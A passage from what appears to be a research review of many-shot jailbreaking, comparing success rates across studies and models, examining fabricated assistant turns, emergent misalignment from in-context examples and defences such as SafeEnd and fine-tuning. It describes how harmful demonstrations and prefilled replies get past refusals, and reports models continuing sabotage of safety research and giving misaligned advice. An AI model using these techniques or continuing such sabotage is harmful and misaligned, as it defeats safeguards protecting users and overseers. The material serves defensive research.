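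Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had trained the model against many-shot jailbreaks, which may have helped it resist long runs of harmful examples without preparing it for other long prompts. The comparison covers only this model, so the result may not hold for others.

### How far to trust these comparisons

The comparisons of content don't show that harmless examples can jailbreak a model on their own, because the malicious instruction stayed in the prompt. In a harmless exchange placed after such an instruction, the assistant carries on without objecting to it, and this apparent acceptance may have weakened the refusals. Repeating the comparison with the ordinary instruction would test this.

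The malicious instruction also requires the model to confirm that it accepts the new rules. Because the judge counted agreement as a sign of harm, it could have scored a confirmation as a success even if nothing dangerous followed. Models near the limit of their context window can also produce incoherent text, which a judge that checks for refusals might misclassify.

The source of the harmful examples is another problem, because they came largely from public datasets, including collections that developers can use for safety training. A model that learned to refuse those requests might recognise them in a prompt and become more cautious, which would make harmful examples look less effective than they are. The researchers raise a related possibility, that Anil and colleagues found an advantage in varied topics because their examples were newly written and unfamiliar to the model.

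The paper does not test any explanation for the late rise. It cites earlier findings that models handle long texts less well, especially the middle portions, and leaves the study of attention and internal activity to future work. Without a tested explanation, it is hard to predict which models will show the rise or at what length.

### Two later tests of the same models

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a more conventional many-shot attack on three open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. To test whether harmful answers depend on a small group of weights, they compared each model with a copy with those weights removed. Their results for the intact models serve as an independent replication.

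The team adapted Ma and colleagues' version of the attack and used all 400 HarmBench requests. They scored responses with StrongREJECT, a classifier that rates each one from 0 to 1 for both willingness and the amount of specific, relevant information. They kept the highest score from three attempts at each request, which raises the figures at every prompt length.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
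|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

None of the three phases appears in these results. The average score rose fairly steadily on both Qwen models. On Llama, it rose until about 64 examples and then levelled off, and the small drop at the end could be due to chance. These are average scores rather than success rates, so a score of 0.43 does not mean that 43% of the attacks worked.

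*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports similar trends in tests without its defence. The attack's success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. On Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples.

Both results conflict with the near-total resistance of Llama 3.1 8B in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. The choice of requests could explain some of the difference, because HarmBench includes requests that models sometimes answer without an attack, while the earlier team had removed such requests. The three attempts in Orgad and colleagues' test would widen the difference. Ma and colleagues also used different examples, which did not come from public collections. No experiment has separated these causes, but two of the three studies found the model clearly vulnerable, so its resistance in the other probably reflects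 that study's set-up.

Replications have found conflicting effects of model size. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in one Claude family generally took fewer examples to jailbreak. With 512 examples and the ordinary instruction, the success rate against Llama also rose with size, from 0% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 70 billion. Against Qwen 2.5, it fell from 92% at 7 billion parameters to 22% at 14 billion and 4% at 72 billion. Size alone is evidently a poor guide to a finished model's vulnerability, perhaps because developers don't give every model in a family equally effective safety training.

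### Commercial models

The same 2026 defence study tested four larger models through programming interfaces. With 256 examples, the attack's success rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are also public. Both rates rose as the prompts grew but stayed far below those for the small open models.

The paper reports rates between 10.1% and 10.5% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench and AdvBench, and labels them as results with 32 examples. But the figures for the open models under the same label match the highest rates in the longer tests, and the paper's text gives a much lower rate for Qwen at 32 examples, so it is unclear how many examples produced the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro results.

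It is also unclear how much the examples contributed. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4 answered 11% of HarmBench requests harmfully with no attack, so a rate of about 10% on that collection might mean the examples had no effect. The AdvBench result is better evidence because GPT-4's baseline there was zero, but GPT-4o's baseline may have been different.

Other attacks worked far better on these models. Crescendo, which uses gradual persuasion over several turns, succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 57% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. X-teaming, another multi-turn attack, succeeded on 89.3% and 36.4%, respectively.

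*LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with similar results, included many-shot jailbreaking among its ten tests of safety with long prompts. Closed commercial models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than open models that had received no extra training for such prompts. However, the result combines all ten tests, and the models chose between four prepared responses instead of writing their own. A model can pick the safe response from a list and still continue a harmful pattern when it writes freely.

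### Newer models, but fewer examples

The most recent models with published results for this type of attack are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested them and five open models that accept both images and text in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They used at most 12 examples, so the attack was few-shot rather than many-shot.

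In the text-only version, the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no examples to 29% with four and 47% with 12. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 19% to 38% and then 51%. Every model showed the same trend, and the rates showed no sign of leveling off at 12 examples.

These rates are surprisingly high for so few examples, partly because of the set-up. The researchers used an older open model to optimise both the examples and the final request, a step that an ordinary many-shot attack doesn't involve. The requests also came from 13 categories that include political lobbying and legal, financial and medical advice. Many people would not consider answers to such requests harmful, and developers have less reason to train their models to refuse them.

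The results do suggest that the content of the examples matters. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of examples at eight and varied the share that were harmful. On GPT-5.4, the text attack succeeded 12% of the time when a quarter of the examples were harmful, barely more than with no examples, and 36% of the time when all of them were. Spreading the harmful examples over eight categories instead of one raised the rate from 26% to 42%.

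Both findings agree with Anil and colleagues and disagree with *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, which found little benefit from harmful or varied content. However, the two studies that disagree used different kinds of harmless examples. Those in the newer study represent safe behaviour, which can include refusals, and a refusal is evidence that the assistant isn't compliant. Those in the older study were answers to ordinary questions, such as questions about Italian law, which don't provide that evidence.

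Zhang and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their results and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were off by about three percentage points on average. The success rate of a few-shot attack on these models seems to change fairly predictably with the number and type of examples, but the curve doesn't establish what would happen with hundreds of examples.

No independent study appears to have tested many-shot jailbreaking on the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, though their developers may have tested it privately. The percentages for older models are a poor basis for estimating how well the attack would work on these newer ones.

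Tests of other attacks show that resistance can weaken from one version of a model to the next, so a good many-shot result for an earlier model would not guarantee the same for a later one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges called the response harmful. Attacks that disguised the request with fixed text transformations succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

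### The studies side by side

Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable, mainly because the studies use different methods to judge success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested three open models with attacks that use languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when the researchers judged responses by searching for stock phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged them under stricter instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

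Many-shot prompts also make success harder to measure. Orgad and colleagues point out that a damaged or confused model may repeat harmful material from the examples without answering the final request. A judge that only checks for harmful content would count this as a success. The defence study used such a judge, Llama Guard 3, so its success rates may be somewhat too high.

The direction of change within each study is more reliable than the differences between them.

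| Study | Models | Largest number of examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | 256 | Success rose with more examples; only Claude 2.0 faced requests for harmful instructions |
| *LongSafety*, by Huang and colleagues | Open models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not given; prompts of up to 32,000 tokens | Closed models did better over ten multiple-choice tests, one of them many-shot |
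| *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,048 | Sharp late rise on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B; little or none on several others |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B | 256 | Scores rose on all three, with a plateau on Llama |
| *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | Peaks of 63.5% and 39.5% on the two small open models; 10.7% and 12.1% on the other two |
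| The same study | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32, according to the paper's label | About 10% on both, with no clear baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, five open models | 12 | Success rose on all seven, using optimised examples and requests |

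## Does it matter that the dialogue is presented as the model's own?

A many-shot prompt shows a model harmful text and attributes that text to an assistant whose turn comes next. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the two. On some models, the same harmful answers had a large effect when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, and almost none when it presented them as documents to consult. But the team measured bad answers to mostly innocent questions rather than compliance with harmful requests, which limits how far the result applies to jailbreaking.

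### Misbehaviour that spreads to unrelated questions

In emergent misalignment, a model picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. This is a different failure from complying with a harmful request. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model that had seen reckless advice on another subject was asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. It recommended breaking off all contact with friends and family at home. The question was harmless, so it was not the kind that refusal training teaches a model to decline.

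Researchers first noticed the problem in fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this misbehaviour disappeared. Presented this way, the code no longer suggested an assistant that would harm its users.

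The same paper found a pattern of internal activity that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and already present before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no such fine-tuning produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out a character the model could already imitate, much as harmful examples in a prompt do under the Bayesian account.

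Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that a prompt can have this effect without fine-tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, narrow harmful examples in the prompt led models to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

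Liu and colleagues objected that "context" can mean several things. Earlier prompts had put the harmful answers in a series of prompt-response pairs, ending with an empty response for the model to fill in. Either the harmful text or the invitation to continue it could have caused the misbehaviour.

### The same answers as behaviour and as evidence

To find out which, the team took bad advice about finance and extreme sports from public datasets and put eight answers into each prompt. In the demonstration version, each answer followed its question, and the prompt ended with an empty response. The document version presented the same answers, word for word, as excerpts to consult, without their questions. Each prompt also contained one of 64 test questions, most on other subjects.

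Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The team repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight answers on each subject, which gave 640 responses per version.

With financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. All ten sets showed the gap in both subjects. It also remained on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, where the rates were 28.6% and 1.1% for finance and 31.4% and 1.4% for sports.

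Two people then labelled 320 of the responses without knowing which version had produced them. By their final labels, the rates were 31.3% and 0% for finance and 26.3% and 1.3% for sports, so the gap doesn't depend on the judge model.

The team acknowledges that the two versions set different tasks. A model that consults a document may reject its contents, while a model that fills in the next response has little reason to depart from the earlier ones. The experiment measures the effect of treating the answers as behaviour rather than information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a particular label or tag.

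### What turns text into a pattern to continue

The team next gave Gemini one set of financial answers in several formats, with 128 responses for each.

| How the prompt presented the harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, ending with an empty response | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, described as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, described as other people's cases | 0.8% |
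| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when the prompt described the answers as mistakes or as someone else's, so the format alone was not enough. The answers also didn't have to look like an assistant's replies, since documents with an instruction to imitate them had the largest effect.

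When the documents contained safe advice of the same length, none of the responses were misaligned, with or without the instruction. Harmful documents with the instruction produced misaligned responses to the same 35 unrelated questions 54.3% of the time for both subjects.

Liu and colleagues accept that the model may have produced these results simply by obeying an instruction to imitate bad behaviour. In the finance test, a description of a misaligned character, with no examples, produced misaligned responses 68.8% of the time. The demonstrations contained no instruction to imitate anything, so they are better evidence about many-shot prompts.

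The effect also disappeared when a system message described the harmful block as untrusted evidence, even though the user's message stayed the same. Without the system message, between 40% and 56% of responses were misaligned across the four combinations of subject and attack. With it, none of the 105 responses in each combination was misaligned. The test used fixed prompts on one model, and nobody tried to get around the system message.

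### Assistant messages and tool outputs

The formats above all appeared inside a single user message. In another experiment, the harmful answers appeared either in the assistant's own turns of a fabricated conversation history or in tool outputs, the results that a program such as a search engine returns to the model. Some of the final user messages included an instruction to continue the earlier pattern, and others did not. The table gives the share of misaligned responses.

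| Model and subject | Assistant turns, no instruction | Assistant turns, instruction | Tool outputs, no instruction | Tool outputs, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the pattern when told to, whether or not the answers appeared as its own earlier turns, while Grok followed it almost only when they did. The difference for Grok was large but not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

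Without an instruction, eight harmful replies under the model's own tag had almost no effect on unrelated questions, even though this format is the closest to a many-shot jailbreak that uses false turns. On the same questions, typed demonstrations ending with an empty response produced misaligned answers more than half the time on Gemini. Presenting text as the model's own is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for misalignment to spread to unrelated questions. One possible reason is that typed demonstrations look like a task with a fixed pattern, while a new question in a real conversation lets the model return to its usual behaviour.

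Genuine tags may also affect models less than developers intend. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to a piece of text. The training data placed identical web text inside different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The team then retagged users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool outputs. On average, the classifiers still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, depending on which of four open models they examined.

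If style outweighs tags this way, a model can process a dialogue typed into one user message partly as the assistant's own words. This would help explain why the attack in the 2024 study still worked after its labels were changed. It fits the results for Gemini, where the dialogue's source made no difference, better than those for Grok, where it did, but Ye and colleagues tested neither model.

### Other models and longer prompts

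The effect was weak or absent in most of the other models. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned responses from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, but this was a quick screening with 32 responses per condition, which could easily miss a rate of one or two percent. Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect. Grok showed a clear gap, though a smaller one than Gemini, with 10.9% misaligned responses after financial demonstrations and none after documents. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples in some tests, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

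Extra examples did not raise the rate of misaligned responses on Gemini either. The rate was 40.6% with two financial examples, 39.7% with eight, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, and refusals became more common in the longer prompts. Many-shot attacks usually become more effective as examples are added. The team used only one sequence of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular examples added rather than their number.

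Narrow examples also seem to carry over differently in the two settings. Anil and colleagues could not jailbreak Claude 2.0 on requests about deception using only examples of discrimination, yet a few pieces of financial advice changed Gemini's answers about unrelated subjects. The models differ, but so do the requests, since models are trained to refuse to help with deception but not to refuse questions about loneliness. How readily examples affect answers to harmless questions is therefore a poor predictor of how many examples a jailbreak would need.

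### Can a model tell that it did not write the replies?

If a model could recognise fabricated replies, it might discount them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recognise inserted text. They used trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which a model's preference stayed the same across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not preferred, presenting it as the model's earlier reply, its reasoning or the opening of its answer. When asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged untampered text.

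Models could also resist a fabricated reply without detecting that it was fabricated. After a false earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 28% of trials while still identifying the reply as its own. An unfamiliar style mainly increased detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly increased resistance. A harmful reply conflicts sharply with a safety-trained model's usual behaviour, so the model might resist it without recognising it as fabricated.

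When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn in an ordinary conversation and simply asked the model to continue, only two of the 14 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ever commented on the change unprompted. None of these experiments involved hundreds of false turns, which might either be easier to notice or come to seem normal.

Models also react to their own text in ways they don't report. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions, especially inside an assistant turn. The pretrained version and chat models with about 2 billion parameters showed no such difference. Larger chat models' predictions therefore seem to depend on whether a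 reply resembles what they would have written. The study didn't test whether this makes a fabricated reply less persuasive.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether recent models continue misconduct that appears in their own history. Another model generated the beginning of an attempt to sabotage a research task, and the tested model had to take over. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four sabotaged research when the history contained no such attempt, so the false history had a small effect on three of them. All four could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in real use.

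Some recent models are still far easier to influence with false text in the assistant's turn. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

### How harmless filler can also work

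In Liu and colleagues' experiments, harmful content was necessary for misbehaviour to spread, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that even meaningless filler weakened some models' refusals. Both findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. The filler tests ended with a harmful request, so the attack succeeded if the model simply stopped refusing. A model normally answers a harmless question helpfully, so a bad answer needs some source for the bad behaviour, which filler doesn't provide.

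The malicious instruction in the filler prompts may also have caused some of the bad behaviour, since Liu and colleagues' description of a misaligned character had a large effect without examples.

The length of a many-shot jailbreak may therefore weaken refusals whatever the examples contain, and the compliant replies in it may also make another compliant reply more likely. The tests in which Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of harmful examples support the idea that content has an effect separate from length.

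Evidence that framing matters for jailbreaks is less direct. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini ordinary questions about finance and sports and gave it eight retrieved documents, some of which contained harmful advice. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the finance answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When it instructed the model to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. As in a jailbreak, the model gave bad advice on the documents' subject, but the questions were harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse them.

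## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

In published tests, short texts that a provider adds after the user's request reduced the attack's success the most. Fine-tuning a model to resist the attack also helps, but researchers disagree about whether the protection lasts as prompts get longer. Separate classifiers avoid much of the prompt-length problem by checking the model's answer. They have also been tested against the most determined human attackers, but those tests covered only weapons-related requests and were not limited to many-shot jailbreaking.

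### Limiting the length of prompts

Anil and colleagues called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but they wanted a solution that kept the benefits of long inputs. The window would have to be very short, because success rates on Claude 2.0 stayed near 1% only up to eight examples, or about 2,000 tokens. Even that limit wouldn't protect a weaker model such as Vicuna.

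### More safety training

Another option is to do more of the training that already teaches models to refuse. Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few fabricated dialogues, which raised *C* in the power law, but it didn't lower the exponent.

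Lowering the exponent would help much more than raising *C*. In the earlier invented example, the harmful answer reached a 50% chance after about 180 examples, and doubling *C* raised that number to about 700. Halving the exponent instead, from 0.5 to 0.25, would raise it to about 31,000. At 256 tokens each, those examples would take up about 8 million tokens, far more than a million-token window can hold.

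The team then trained models on the attack. In the supervised version, each training prompt contained up to ten invented exchanges that mixed harmless and harmful questions and answers in different combinations, and the final reply was always safe. When the team tested the model with up to 30 examples, the curve had again moved up without becoming much flatter.

Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten examples had the same result. Increasing these prompts to as much as half of the training mix made no clear difference.

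The supervised training taught the model to give safe answers by default. Harmless examples in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model was already giving one. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely. Anil and colleagues concluded that none of these methods gave lasting protection, but they left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might work.

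### Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3

Meta reported a much better result three months later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely despite examples of unsafe behaviour in the prompt. To test the models, Meta built artificial chat histories from unsafe exchanges and ended each with an unrelated request. According to the paper, the training effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

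Outsiders can't check these results, because the benchmarks are internal. Meta acknowledges this and for the same reason doesn't name the competing models in its comparisons. The test may also have been fairly easy to pass if the unsafe exchanges in each history were all on similar subjects. In the 2024 study, varied examples also worked on a new subject, but examples from a single unrelated category did not.

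The claim about false refusals also has a gap, because Meta didn't measure them on the many-shot benchmark. It normally measures them with borderline prompts, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, but it had none for this benchmark. A model that refused everything after a long run of harmful exchanges would have got a perfect score.

Such a model would frustrate some legitimate users. A company that moderates online forums might paste in 300 correctly labelled abusive messages and ask the model to label the next one. Meta's figures don't show whether its training made models more likely to refuse this kind of request.

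Independent tests partly support Meta's claim. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Llama 3.1 70B with an ordinary instruction answered no more than 6% of harmful requests at any length up to 256 examples, but 78% at 512. The protection may therefore not extend far beyond the lengths Meta reported.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse in most tests, including one where the attack's success rate reached 63.5%. Meta's published safety results focus on its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The company found that its 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to become comparably safe.

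### Fine-tuning with disguised labels

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, published in April 2025 by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, combines fine-tuning with simple input cleaning. Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. The cleaning removes genuine role tags from the user's text, so an attacker has to mark the speakers with invented labels. This is meant to make the model less likely to treat the invented exchanges as its own conversation.

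The pair fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used invented labels in place of the standard tags. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities. The attacks came from one collection of harmful requests and one of insults, and the researchers held back part of each for testing. They also tested the model on two collections of harmful requests not used in training.

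The table shows how often the models gave inappropriate answers, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts had 48 examples, except in the third harmful collection, where only 28 fitted.

| Test questions | Original model, standard tags | Original model, invented labels | Fine-tuned model, standard tags | Fine-tuned model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, used in training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
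| Harmful requests, second collection | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack, even on the two unfamiliar collections. On its own, removing the tags stopped harmful answers but not insults.

An attacker who can supply a false conversation history avoids this cleaning, because the provider's own software adds genuine tags to the invented replies.

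Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened the NLL curve, whereas Anil and colleagues found that it only raised the starting point. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the invented labels in the training data, without which the model didn't generalise beyond what it had seen. They also suggest that removing tags worked well partly because a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels, so larger models might be easier to fool. The difference in prompt lengths may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested on similar lengths, up to about 50. The later experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of a familiar length, and the earlier one suggests that this resistance weakens in longer prompts.

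In the later paper, the fine-tuned model's curve still sloped down slightly on the first harmful collection, and the researchers estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a prompt of the predicted length. On the other three collections, the curve was flat or rising, which gives no reason to expect the defence to fail.

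The measured drawbacks were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples equally well. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fine-tuning did change the model's style in long, ordinary conversations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies to real users' conversations, it rated the original model's better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model gave less explanation and used fewer lists. The researchers thought more varied training conversations would probably fix this.

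They also tried to mark text as the user's or the assistant's by changing the model's internal activity directly. The change was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal use. Another method flattened the curve very well, but it trained the model to predict the fabricated harmful replies. The pair decided not to pursue it because the model might have been learning the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

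### Adding refusals to the prompt

A provider can also add examples to the prompt in which the assistant refuses. Wei and colleagues found that two such examples cut the success rate of a ten-example attack on Vicuna from 87% to 56%. Interpolating from their other results suggests that an attack with about six examples would have had the same success rate without the defence, so each refusal offset roughly two harmful examples.

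Adding a few refusals to the prompt does little against hundreds of harmful examples. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals at the start of attacks on Claude 2.0, and the success rate with 205 harmful examples fell only from 61% to 54%. They thought it impractical to add enough refusals to match the length of each attack.

The position of refusal examples in the prompt seems to matter far more than their number. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, which adds one harmful request and a refusal after the user's final request. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example in the middle of the prompt reduced the rate only to 42.5%, and placing it at the start reduced it only to 58.0%. SafeEnd also remained effective as the attack grew from 32 examples to 256.

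Wei and colleagues' theorem can't explain this, because it gives a refusal the same weight wherever it appears. The paper's explanation is that a refusal acts like a strong training step in the opposite direction. A simpler possibility is that text close to the reply has more influence on it.

The paper compares SafeEnd with several other defences on the same model. Goal prioritisation makes the model write five possible replies and rank them, while MTSA and MUSE fine-tune it on safe behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

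| Defence | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 0.9 seconds |
| Ten safe examples | 55.0% | 0.3 seconds |
| Goal prioritisation | 52.0% | 7.5 seconds |
| MTSA | 28.0% | none, after 5.5 hours of training |
| MUSE | 25.0% | none, after 4.2 hours of training |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.05 seconds |

The perplexity filter's poor result is unsurprising, since many-shot prompts consist of ordinary sentences. MUSE was the best of the trained defences, but on one test it raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 9% to 28%. SafeEnd raised that rate only to 9.2%, and the model's average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6.

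SafeEnd adds only a few lines of text, yet it also reduced the success rof two gradual-persuasion attacks from as high as 100% to exactly 0% on all four models in the main test. These results may overstate how well it works, because a model might sometimes have responded to the added example instead of the attacker's request, and the judge would have counted that as a success for the defence. Normal scores on harmless tasks suggest that this didn't happen often with ordinary prompts.

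The added example is also fixed, and the attacks in the main tests weren't designed to overcome it. An attacker who knew the wording could look for examples that made the model ignore it. The defence's benefit on commercial models was small in absolute terms, because the many-shot attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence.

Using more safe examples can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues added eight examples to every prompt and ran standard tests on models that accept images and text. The average score fell from 79.1 to 76.8 for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and from 59.2 to 56.1 for one with 2 billion.

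The team therefore built a version with a detector that first estimates how risky a prompt is. Prompts that look safe go straight to the model, those that look clearly harmful get a refusal, and only the uncertain ones receive safe examples. This spares most users the loss of quality, but the defence depends on how well the detector rates prompts designed to mislead it.

### Adding a warning

The most effective defence in the 2024 study was a written warning. Anil and colleagues put a paragraph before the user's prompt and a one-sentence reminder after it. In the paragraph, they told Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless. The warning cut the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every attack length the team tested.

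According to the paper's main text, this test used requests about deception, but the appendix describes a mix of all four harm categories. The 61% figure fits the appendix's description better, because the earlier success rate for deception alone was 73%. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since a fall to 2% would be large in either case.

In their announcement of the attack, published on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues attributed the same fall to a technique that involved "classification and modification of the prompt". The paper describes only the modification. They added the warning to every prompt in the test, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier could identify many-shot prompts.

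The team didn't measure the warning's side effects, leaving that to future work. The warning might have made Claude 2.0 refuse more harmless requests or answer them more cautiously. The team also didn't test the two halves of the warning separately, but the SafeEnd results suggest that the reminder at the end provided most of the protection.

Research on system messages supports this. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put a safety instruction at the start of a prompt and inserted different amounts of text from old books between it and a handwritten jailbreak. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the instruction worked well when it was close to the attack, but its protection weakened as the gap grew. Eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it. The experiment didn't use many-shot prompts, but those create the same gap between a system message and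 the final request.

Lowet and Kurzeja propose moving the safety instruction from the prompt into the model. They trained small add-ons, which modify the model's weights or internal activity, on about 18,000 invented documents in which an AI gives good advice or behaves well in a story. Because the add-ons act on every token, they kept working however long the prompt was. The main versions increased refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model somewhat worse at writing code and using tools. Lowet and Kurzeja tested the add-ons only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

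### Checking the answer with a separate classifier

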